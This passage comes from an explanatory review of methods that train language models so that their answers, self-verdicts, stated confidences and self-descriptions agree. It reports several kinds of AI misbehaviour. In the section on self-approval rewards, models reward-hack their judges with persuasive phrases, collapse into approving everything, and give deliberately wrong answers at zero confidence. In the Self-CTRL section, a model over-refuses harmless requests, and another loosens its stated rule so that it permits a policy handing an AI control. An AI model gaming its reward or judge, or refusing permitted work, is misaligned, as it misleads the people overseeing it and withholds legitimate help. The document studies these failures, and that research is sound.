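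Length has a similar effect, because each extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1. In one task that Rodriguez and colleagues used in 2026, a model must turn a sentence about uncomfortable boots into an email with at least ten placeholders, such as "[name]". Short, generic emails that break the rule can be far more probable than longer ones that follow it. For this prompt, a correct email outscored an incorrect one only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

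### A model of a rational answerer

To separate frequency from doubt, Rodriguez and colleagues described how an ideal answerer would behave. Given a question $x$, every possible answer $y$ is either valid or invalid, but the answerer may not know which. It therefore gives a probability $p(\mathbf{v} \mid x)$ to each possible list $\mathbf{v}$ of valid answers. In its role as validator, it approves $y$ with the total probability of the lists that include it:

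$$p_V(y \mid x) = \sum_{\mathbf{v}:\, v_y = 1} p(\mathbf{v} \mid x),$$

where $v_y = 1$ means that $y$ is on the list.

To answer the question, it draws a list according to these beliefs and then chooses $y$ from that list with probability $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{v}, x)$. It may strongly prefer some valid answers to others. If asked for a wrong answer, it chooses an answer $y$ that is not on the list, with probability $\pi'(y \mid \mathbf{v}, x)$. Let $p_G$ be the overall probability that it produces $y$ when asked for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}$ the overall probability when asked for a wrong one.

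Only lists that include $y$ contribute to $p_G$, and only lists that exclude it contribute to $p_{G'}$. Let $g$ be the average of $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{v}, x)$ over the lists that include $y$, and $g'$ the average of $\pi'(y \mid \mathbf{v}, x)$ over the lists that exclude it, with each list weighted by its probability. Then

$$p_G = p_V\, g,$$

$$p_{G'} = (1 - p_V)\, g'.$$

For example, the probability of answering "helium" is the probability that helium is valid, multiplied by how readily the answerer says "helium" when it is. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem, which holds whenever $p_V$ is strictly between 0 and 1:

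$$\frac{p_V}{1 - p_V} = r\,\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{g'}{g}.$$

The factor $r$ compares how readily the answerer offers a word $y$ as a wrong answer, when it treats $y$ as wrong, with how readily it offers $y$ as a correct answer, when it treats $y$ as correct. If both depend only on how common the word is, $r$ is 1.

Suppose a model has to name a noble gas, and $r = 1$. The figures for helium and oganesson, a rare synthetic element, are invented:

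| Candidate | $p_G$: correct answer requested | $p_{G'}$: wrong answer requested | Ratio | Implied approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Oganesson | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 20 | 0.95 |

The model is 400 times as likely to answer "helium" as "oganesson", but it is also 400 times as likely to give helium as a wrong answer. The word's frequency therefore cancels out in the ratio of these two probabilities, which implies an approval probability of $20/21 \approx 0.95$ for both answers. A validator that approved both at that rate would be fully consistent with the generator, even though the raw probabilities differ greatly.

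### FLORA's training loss

FLORA, short for Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment, uses this result to train the answers to follow the verdicts. It estimates $p_V$ from the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks the model whether a candidate is correct, and $p_G$ from the candidate's probability after the ordinary question. For $p_{G'}$, it uses a prompt that requests an incorrect answer. The corrected score is

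$$s(y) = \log p_G(y \mid x) - \log p_{G'}(y \mid x).$$

Developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on request, so the estimate of $p_{G'}$ may be poor. Rodriguez and colleagues call the version of FLORA that requests a wrong answer FLORA-Neg. Another version, FLORA-PMI, takes less compute and subtracts the log probability of the text without the question. It is named after *pointwise mutual information*, a standard measure of how much more probable one thing becomes given another.

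The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big) + \lambda_G\, \mathcal{L}_G + \lambda_V\, \mathcal{L}_V .$$

In the first part, $y^+$ is the candidate that the validator rates higher and $y^-$ is the one it rates lower. $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on answers with correct labels, and $\mathcal{L}_V$ is the same loss on true verdicts. The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_V$ control how much the labels count. Candidates without labels contribute only to the first part.

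Adding nitrogen, which isn't a noble gas, to the example shows what the correction changes. If the model gives nitrogen a probability of 0.05 as a correct answer and 0.30 as a wrong one, its ratio is 1/6, which implies an approval probability of about 0.14. The validator gives oganesson a higher approval probability, but the generator is 50 times as likely to produce "nitrogen". With raw probabilities, the first part of the loss would be $\ln(1 + 50) \approx 3.93$, and training would push strongly to make "oganesson" more common or "nitrogen" rarer. With corrected scores, oganesson leads by a factor of $20 \div \tfrac{1}{6} = 120$, and the loss is only $\ln(1 + 1/120) \approx 0.008$, so FLORA changes almost nothing when the two roles already agree.

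FLORA also avoids some of RankAlign's problems by choosing its pairs differently. Both candidates in a pair answer the same question, and the validator must clearly prefer one of them. If a candidate has a label, FLORA drops the pair when following the validator would lower a correct answer or raise a wrong one. This keeps training from copying the validator's known mistakes, but it means that FLORA uses ground truth, unlike consistency fine-tuning.

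### How well FLORA works

Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA on three tasks. IFEval contains writing instructions with conditions that can mostly be checked by rule, like the ten placeholders. HumanEval contains Python exercises with unit tests. The third task asks for a member of a category, such as a fruit. For each question, the researchers assembled correct and incorrect candidates, mostly written by other models or taken from psychology experiments, and tested whether the model ranked them properly. They left out combinations of model and task where the verdicts were too poor to learn from.

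Before any training, subtracting the unconditional log probability raised the AUROC of Gemma-2-9b's generator scores on IFEval from 57.5 to 81.0, where 50 is chance. The scores' correlation with the verdicts rose from 16.3 to 44.0, so much of the apparent conflict came from frequency and length. The result was less clear for code, where this correction raised Gemma-4-31b's AUROC from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4.

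In the main comparison, every method uses a correction at test time. Each cell shows the AUROC of the generator scores, followed by their correlation with the verdicts.

| Task and model | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | Consistency fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA-PMI | FLORA-Neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9b | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 58.7 / 0.8 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 | 60.8 / 34.4 |
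| IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 69.8 / 22.4 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 | 66.0 / 44.7 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31b | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 74.9 / 49.0 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 92.2 / 66.8 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 92.6 / 53.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 83.2 / 58.9 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9b | 81.2 / 48.0 | 88.1 / 64.0 | 85.3 / 50.8 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 | 92.3 / 72.2 |
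| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 / 42.9 | 82.6 / 48.6 | 80.1 / 56.6 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 87.3 / 69.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

FLORA's clearest success is on IFEval with Gemma-2-9b, where FLORA-PMI raised the correlation from 35.5 to 62.8 while every older method lowered it. The test had only 20 prompts, but the gain is much larger than the 4.4-point standard error of the 62.8. On categories, RankAlign did about as well as FLORA. The answers there are single words, which vary less in length than emails or programs, so the correction may make less difference.

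Consistency fine-tuning cut the IFEval correlation to 0.8. This version keeps a candidate only if its generator and validator scores are both above average or both below. It would discard a long, correct email with a high approval score and a low raw probability, so it may have removed the examples the model most needed to learn from.

Neither version of FLORA was reliably better than the other. On IFEval, FLORA-Neg lowered Gemma-2-9b's AUROC from 78.2 to 60.8, but on HumanEval it gave Gemma-4-31b the best result of any method. A developer would have to test both on each new task.

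The HumanEval results need particular caution. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted correct answers to which a model would assign low probability, so they changed the variable names in every correct solution to capital letters. In their published example, the incorrect solution keeps its lowercase names. If all the incorrect solutions do, a trained model could tell correct from incorrect solutions by capitalization, without checking whether the code works. This would inflate the gains of every trained method and might help explain why plain fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 94.1 with Qwen, compared with 88.9 for the better FLORA version.

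Another experiment removed the frequency correction from training but kept it at test time. On IFEval, the correlation fell only from 62.8 to 61.1, so most of that gain must have come from other parts of the method, such as comparing answers to the same question and using labels. The AUROC fell from 85.1 to 78.5, about the same as the untrained model's. On this benchmark, the correction therefore did more to separate correct answers from incorrect ones than to make the model's answers and verdicts agree. On HumanEval, however, removing it lowered the correlation from 76.3 to 60.2.

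FLORA could have raised the correlation by making the verdicts worse, so Rodriguez and colleagues also checked the verdicts' accuracy. Accuracy rose with both versions of FLORA, by 1 to 8 points on IFEval and by 11 to 17 on HumanEval. On categories it fell by 0.6 to 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Plain fine-tuning also improved the verdicts on HumanEval, by 8 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so labels probably explain much of FLORA's improvement on that benchmark.

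### From better scores to better answers

The theorem holds exactly for the ideal answerer, but FLORA drops the factor $r$ by assuming that it is close to 1. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check. For ranking, it is enough for $r$ to be the same for every candidate answer to a question, because it then adds the same amount to each log-odds and cancels when FLORA compares two answers.

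Even this weaker condition can fail. A model asked for a wrong example of a noble gas may choose a near miss, such as nitrogen, far more often than an absurd answer, such as "carpet", and word frequency may explain little of the difference. Language models also lack the single, coherent set of beliefs that the theorem assumes, so the three prompts may draw on different sets.

A larger limitation is that Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA on fixed candidates and don't show that it improves the single answer a model would give. The corrected score is a ratio, so it can rise because $p_{G'}$ falls while $p_G$ stays the same. The model would then be less likely to offer the answer as a wrong one, but no more likely to give it when asked the question. Someone could use the corrected score to choose among several sampled answers, but the model's verdicts could also do this. After FLORA-PMI training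 on categories, the verdicts separated correct from incorrect candidates better than the generator scores did (AUROC 94.5 vs. 92.5 for Gemma-2-9b, and 96.0 vs. 87.3 for Qwen).

Of the three methods, only consistency fine-tuning has been tested on the full answers a model writes after training. Those tests showed modest gains for a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023 and some losses for a smaller one. FLORA still lacks a simple test, which is to ask the trained model new questions and check whether more of its usual answers are correct.

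## What happens when a model is rewarded for judging its own answers?

FLORA and its predecessors train on fixed candidates or filtered pairs. With reinforcement learning, a model can instead answer a question, judge its answer, and receive a reward based directly on the verdict. What the model learns depends on whether the reward is for agreement or for accuracy.

### What always saying "Yes" earns

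Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always says "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. It always agrees with itself, but only 60% of its verdicts are right. If it gets a reward of 1 for each "Yes", its average reward is 1, the maximum. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, its average reward is 0.60, and it can earn more by learning to reject its mistakes. This second reward is the same as $L_j$ and, unlike the first, requires ground truth.

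Rewarding accuracy works less well when errors are rare. If 95% of the answers are correct, a judge that always says "Yes" earns an average reward of 0.95. A judge that approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones is more useful, but it earns only $0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.895$. About 70% of its "No" verdicts would be false alarms, so it would earn more by approving everything. The last column of the table shows a balanced reward, which gives correct and wrong answers the same total weight.

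| Answers correct | Verdicts | Reward for agreement | Reward for accuracy | Balanced reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always "Yes" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 60% | Useful judge | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 95% | Always "Yes" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 95% | Useful judge | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

If 95% of the model's answers are correct, balancing makes each wrong answer count 19 times as much as each correct one. Developers can get the same effect by training the verdicts on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

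### Training on checked answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, three small Qwen2.5 models solve maths problems, and a program checks the results against reference answers. Each model then judges a sample of its own solutions and earns a reward for each verdict that matches the program's result. Half the solutions in each batch are correct and half are wrong, and the researchers leave out problems that a model never solved.

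Training on verdicts alone worked about as well as training on answers alone. The researchers also tried three ways of combining the two rewards. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| What earned a reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
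| Verdicts first, then answers | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between rewarding answers and rewarding verdicts beat rewarding answers alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Rewarding both in every step was worse than alternating for all three models, and for the largest it was also worse than rewarding answers alone.

Judging a maths solution usually involves working through the problem, so practice at judging may also be practice at solving. In another test, the researchers inserted mistakes into partial solutions and asked the 7B models to continue. The model trained on verdicts recovered more often than the one trained on answers. Training on verdicts may help less with trivia, because checking an answer can't supply a fact the model never learned.

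Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, reward both skills in every step. Their method, RISE, gives each solution the score

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is boxed and correct,} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it is boxed but wrong,} \\ -1 & \text{if it is not boxed.} \end{cases}$$

The model then receives its solution with these rules and has to predict the score. RISE scores the prediction on the same scale, so a properly formatted verdict earns $1.5 L_j - 0.5$. The comparison models were trained the same way but without the judging task. The table shows averages across five maths benchmarks.

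| Model | Answers correct, plain | Answers correct, RISE | Verdicts correct, plain | Verdicts correct, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The verdicts improved greatly, but the answers hardly improved. Most of the 7B model's 1.2-point gain came from one competition, AMC 2023.

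The plain models' verdicts were right only 3 to 5 points more often than their answers, as one would expect if they approved nearly everything. Some of the improvement under RISE may come from rejecting more answers rather than from telling right answers from wrong ones. If the 1.5B model had rejected every answer, up to about 76% of its verdicts would have been right, slightly more than the 74.5% it achieved. There is better evidence that the 7B model can judge its answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, 84% of its verdicts were right. Approving every answer would have scored 75%, and rejecting every answer at most 25%.

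RISE has the model judge its current solutions. When Liu and colleagues had it judge solutions saved from another model instead, its answers were about as good but its verdicts were much less accurate. A model's mistakes change as it learns, so old examples may no longer resemble the errors it has to catch.

### Rewarding a stated probability

A bare "Yes" earns the same reward whether the model is nearly certain or just guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a probability $q$ that its answer is correct. With $L_r$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

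$$R = L_r - (q - L_r)^2 .$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating $p$ as its confidence.

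The reward for correctness is essential because the model writes both the answer and the probability in one output. If the Brier score were the only reward, the model could deliberately name Sydney as Australia's capital, state a probability of 0 that this is correct, and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may exploit such a reward in this way.

They also prove that not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score has no limit on its penalties. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn $0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0.

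The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on maths. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA so the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. The table compares their method, RLCR, with plain reinforcement learning for correctness. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual accuracy, so 0 is ideal.

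| Training and test | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, same task | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths, five other tasks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little effect on accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, though, the model's stated probabilities were still off by more than 20 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high probabilities to several answers that couldn't all be correct.

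A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is correct 70% of the time and assigns every answer a probability of 70%, its calibration error is zero. AUROC measures how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, RLCR also raised AUROC from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69. On maths, RLCR reached 0.67, but a separate classifier trained to judge the plain model's solutions reached 0.78.

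Rare errors are still a problem with this reward, because most of it comes from answering correctly and little from spotting the few mistakes. A model with 95% accuracy earns an average of 0.90 if it always claims certainty and 0.9025 if it always states 95% confidence. If it knew exactly which answers were wrong, it would earn 0.95.

### Testing the reasoning behind an answer

A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) look for this with follow-up questions in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*. Their method, CREST, has a model write 16 pieces of reasoning for each multiple-choice question and choose an answer based on each. The model then uses each piece of reasoning to judge every option separately as correct or incorrect.

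CREST uses the answer key in both training steps, although it is sometimes grouped with methods that need no ground truth. One score, $z$, is 1 if the chosen answer matches the key. The other, $\tilde z$, counts how many of the $F$ options the model judged correctly. CREST fine-tunes the model on reasoning with $z = 1$ and $\tilde z \ge F - t$, where $t$ is the number of mistakes allowed. It then uses *preference learning*, which trains the model to favour reasoning that scores higher on a mix of the two.

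The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B on ReClor (logic), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CSQA (common sense).

| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning filtered by final answer | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning also filtered by follow-ups | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Full CREST | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Correct answers only, no reasoning | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

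The follow-up filter added 0.7 to 1.7 points, even though it left less training data. Allowing some mistakes helped, and the best limit was two on ARC-Challenge and CSQA and three on ReClor. But on ReClor, training on the correct answers did much better than CREST.

The follow-up score also gives a lot of credit for consistent mistakes. On CSQA, which has five options per question, reasoning that firmly supports a wrong option leads the model to approve that option and reject the correct one, but the model still correctly rejects the other three. This reasoning scores 3 out of 5, as did about 60% of the reasoning that led to wrong answers. Rejecting all five options would score 4. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that counting every option equally hides such differences. The filter also requires a correct final answer, so it still excludes reasoning that supports a wrong option.

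Rewarding consistent reasoning can also make it more consistent without making the answers more accurate. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *CLARITY* that ordinary reinforcement learning on law exam questions raised the share of responses with logical fallacies from 7% to 31%. To address this, they used a separate small model to identify which options the reasoning supports. The trained model loses reward if these don't match its final choice, and it still needs the correct answer to earn the full reward. Averaged over law and medicine, 92% of responses were consistent with this method, compared with 75% with ordinary training, but accuracy was about 61% with both.

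### Rewarding the model's own approval

Without ground truth, a developer can reward each answer according to how strongly the model approves it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used as the reward the log probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the correct answers. Some of the early rise may have come from learning to present answers in the required format.

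With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write solutions that would persuade the judge, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". This is called *reward hacking*, getting a high reward without doing the intended task.

Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the collapse, because the trained model found patterns that most of them approved. Keeping the judge fixed isn't reliable either, since accuracy also began to fall with two fixed judges from other model families. Showing the judge some correct answers helped far more. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

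Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure, "always-yes collapse", in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. The model judged its own replies against a checklist, and its reward depended on how many items it approved. After 400 training steps, its score on the IFEval benchmark had dropped from 73.9% to 55.1%.

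When the same parameters produce both the reply and the verdict, training can raise the reward by improving the replies or by making the verdicts more lenient. Nothing in the reward favours better replies over more lenient verdicts. The model is also likely to be overconfident about the replies it produces most readily.

To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the verdicts on labelled examples and on recent replies that the model had judged with confidence. They penalised "Yes" votes on replies that had failed any part of the checklist, and took eight votes on each item. This version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The penalty needed careful tuning. In a simpler version, a strong penalty gave 74.8% and a weaker one gave 75.6%.

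The quality of the judge mattered more than whether the model judged itself. In separate runs of 200 steps, using a larger model as the judge raised the score to 84.0%, while using the untrained starting model left it at 73.8%. The starting model's verdicts couldn't become more lenient during training, but they were too poor to improve the model being trained.

### Rewarding the most common answer

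A similar collapse occurs when the reward depends on agreement between answers rather than on a verdict. The model answers the same question many times and earns a reward each time it gives the most common answer. Suppose it names Sydney as Australia's capital in 50% of samples and Canberra in 40%. Each "Sydney" earns a reward, so training makes "Sydney" more common until the model rarely says anything else. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

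In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a sudden jump in the reward for agreement among a model's own answers coincided with a collapse in accuracy on held-out questions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a model could make its answers agree by giving "0" as the final answer, even when its reasoning was right. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes several safeguards, such as detecting when correct answers are disappearing from the votes. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

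### SERL rewards coherent comparisons

Stories and summaries have no reference answer to check against, so *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare its own outputs. For each prompt, the model writes four responses and judges each of the six possible pairs four times. The number of comparisons a response wins determines both its reward and its rank among the four. A judgment earns 1 if the response it chose ranks above the one it rejected, −1 if it ranks below and 0 if they tie.

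A judge that has to choose between two responses can't approve both, but it could always choose the first. SERL reverses the order in half of the comparisons, so if the judge always chose the first, each response would win half its comparisons. All four responses would then tie, and the judgments would receive no reward (ignoring a small correction for length).

However, SERL rewards a model for applying a standard consistently, whether or not the standard is good. A judge that always preferred the response with more adjectives would produce a perfectly coherent ranking and earn the full reward. Training would then make the model use more adjectives. If a misaligned model preferred harmful responses, the same training could strengthen that preference.

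Ou and colleagues found that, without a correction for length, the model's summaries grew from about 600 tokens to over 1,000 within a few dozen training steps. SERL therefore counts only comparisons between responses of similar length and gives a slightly larger reward when the shorter one wins.

Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model picks a model's replies over those of a reference model. The table gives win rates adjusted for length. Self-Rewarding trains a model on its own scores for its responses but doesn't train it to judge. Meta-Rewarding trains a model both to respond and to judge, using batches of saved outputs. Ou and colleagues left out the initial supervised training that these two methods normally use, which may have put both methods at a disadvantage.

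| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.4% |
| Self-Rewarding | 51.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 54.7% |
| SERL | 59.9% |
| SERL without the reward for judgments | 54.5% |
| SERL without the reward for responses | 51.5% |
| SERL without reversing the order | 54.0% |

Rewarding coherent judgments accounted for much of SERL's gain, but training with that reward alone made the model slightly worse. In the maths result, by contrast, training on verdicts alone improved the answers, possibly because those verdicts had to match ground truth, while SERL's judgments only had to match each other.

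GPT-4o also preferred the trained model's summaries and stories to the original's, with win rates of 63% and 62%. These tests measure what other language models prefer, so they don't show whether SERL makes a model more truthful. The gains came within 48 training steps. The model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on its own approval also improved at first and collapsed only much later, so longer runs would be needed to show whether SERL is stable.

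## When two outputs of a model conflict, which one should training change?

If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital and then rejects that answer, training should correct the verdict, but if it names Sydney and rejects it, training should correct the answer. A consistency score can't show which output to change, because changing either one would remove the contradiction. Any method that trains for consistency therefore has to choose between them. RankAlign mainly changes a model's verdicts to fit its answers, while FLORA changes the answers to fit the verdicts.

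Developers face the same choice when a model's description of its own conduct conflicts with that conduct. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues call training the description to match the conduct *self-description*, and training the conduct to match the description *self-alignment*. Two experiments from 2026 show that this choice makes a large difference.

### One reward for two outputs

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models in both directions. They ask a model a general question about itself, $x_{\text{meta}}$, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination. Its reply, $y_{\text{meta}}$, is the explanation. In a separate conversation, the model gets a concrete request $x$ and produces a response $y$, its behaviour. It sees neither output while writing the other. A score $\phi$ is high when the explanation predicts the behaviour, and training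 raises the average score by following the *policy gradient*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y_{\text{meta}} \mid x_{\text{meta}})\big)\,\phi\Big].$$

The first term raises the probability of behaviour that fits the explanation, and the second raises the probability of explanations that fit the behaviour. Both are multiplied by the same score, so the formula does not depend on which output was wrong.

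Suppose a model claims in 90% of samples that it would refuse a certain request, but refuses it only 20% of the time. The claim and the behaviour agree in $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 26\%$ of pairs. If the two probabilities can move independently, training both for agreement at first lowers the 90% and raises the 20%. Because the claim starts further from 50% than the behaviour does, the model ends up both claiming to refuse and refusing. If it had claimed to refuse in only 70% of samples, it would have ended up claiming to comply and complying. In this simple case, joint training preserves whichever output the model gave more consistently, whether or not that output was right.

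One-sided training keeps only one of the two terms. *Explanation training* changes what the model claims, and *behaviour training* changes what it does. A weight $\lambda$ mixes them, from 0 for pure explanation training to 1 for pure behaviour training. Because the same parameters produce both outputs, training one can also change the other. Pres and colleagues therefore record samples of the output that should stay the same and penalise the model if those samples become less probable.

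### Coins with a hidden bias

The first test used 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce flips of every coin. For 50 coins, they also taught it to state the probability of heads in a short Python function. For the other 50, the fine-tuning data included only flips. They gave the model explanation training on 40 of those coins and kept the last ten for testing.

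The score is the average log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the probability of heads it states. If the model has produced 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.3 scores −0.95. The score is always highest when the stated probability equals the actual share of heads, so this training doesn't need the true probabilities.

The researchers compared stated probabilities with actual ones using $R^2$, which is 1 if they all match and 0 if the statements do no better than giving the average for every coin. On the ten held-out coins, consistency training raised the $R^2$ between the model's statements and its own flips from 0.24 to 0.64. The $R^2$ between its statements and the true probabilities reached 0.63. A control model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62 and 0.69 on the same two measures. Consistency training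 generalised about as well as direct teaching, since such small differences mean little with only ten coins and one training run. On the 40 coins used in training, the consistency-trained model was less precise than the control, with an $R^2$ of 0.60 against the true probabilities compared with 1.00.

Choosing which output to change was easy here because the model had learned the flips from data but had never learned to state these probabilities, so its statements were the weaker output. Training the flips to match the statements would also have made the model consistent, but it would have damaged what the model had learned.

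### Rules about refusing

The second test used requests that a model might refuse. Pres and colleagues sorted the requests into ten categories, such as privacy and stereotypes, and used 756 requests from eight of the categories for training. For each category, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to state what it would write, what it would not write, and under which conditions.

No formula can check a reply against a rule in plain English, so eight versions of the untrained model acted as judges. Four were instructed to favour a moral theory (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics), and four to reject one. Each version judged whether the reply followed the stated rule, and $\phi$ was the average probability of "Yes". The versions should disagree about whether a reply follows a vague rule. In earlier attempts, models had often drifted towards stating the same general principle, such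 as "be safe", for every category. A model could also get a high score by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. To prevent this, behaviour training also rewarded the model for engaging with requests that the rule didn't require it to refuse.

The paper's two main results come from training in opposite directions. For the first, an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each rule Llama stated and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before explanation training and 92% afterward, when it still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules permitted. For the second, behaviour training cut the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench set that succeeded from 15.0% to 0.5%.

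| Training | Predicted refusals that were correct | Gain from reading the rule | HarmBench failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Explanation only | 92% | 0.81 | – |
| Both | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% |

(Explanation training also lowered HarmBench failures, but by less than behaviour training did.)

The rise from 36% to 92% may overstate the improvement, because the auditor wrote different requests for each rule. After explanation training, the privacy rule prohibited instructions for identity theft, and in one request the auditor asked for a way to get someone's Social Security number. When a rule mentions only blatant harms, the auditor writes blatant requests, which the model would probably have refused anyway.

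The third column comes from a test without this problem. The auditor predicted how the model would react to a fixed set of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rules. The gain is the improvement in accuracy from seeing the rules, as a share of the largest improvement possible. Without the rules, the auditor was right about 73% of the time both before and after explanation training. A gain of 0.81 means that the new rules raised this to about 95%, while the old rules had slightly lowered it.

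Behaviour training made the model easier to predict without its rules (78.5% accuracy), but accuracy fell to about 72% when the rules were provided. The position paper had suggested that each direction of training would help the other, since a better-aligned model should be easier to explain. This was true of the model's general conduct but not of its stated rules. Pres and colleagues think the untrained rules were so vague that training the model to obey them mostly made it generically more cautious. It also refused 10% of harmless requests after training, up from at most 3%.

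One request shows how training can change either a model's answer or its rule. A user asks for a policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over a software company's product priorities. The original model wrote the policy, and all eight judges found that this broke its rule. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still wrote the policy but no longer claimed that it would refuse. Its rule for requests about AI control now ruled out only things like instructions for hacking credit card systems or descriptions of suicide methods, and all eight judges found the reply consistent with the rule. Both trained models got the maximum score.

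As controls, Pres and colleagues trained models with judges that were given only the explanation or only the behaviour. On validation requests, the explanation-only control scored 0.42 for consistency, compared with 0.84 for explanation training, and the behaviour-only control scored 0.61, compared with 0.77 for behaviour training. Comparing the two outputs therefore improved consistency. But the behaviour-only control did slightly better than behaviour training in the auditor's first test, so the stated rule may have added little in that test.

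The method also needs both requests that the model complies with and requests that it refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request in training, so its rules about refusing were never tested. A vague rule scored as well as a precise one, and explanation training improved the auditor's predictions only slightly.

### One verdict on many rules

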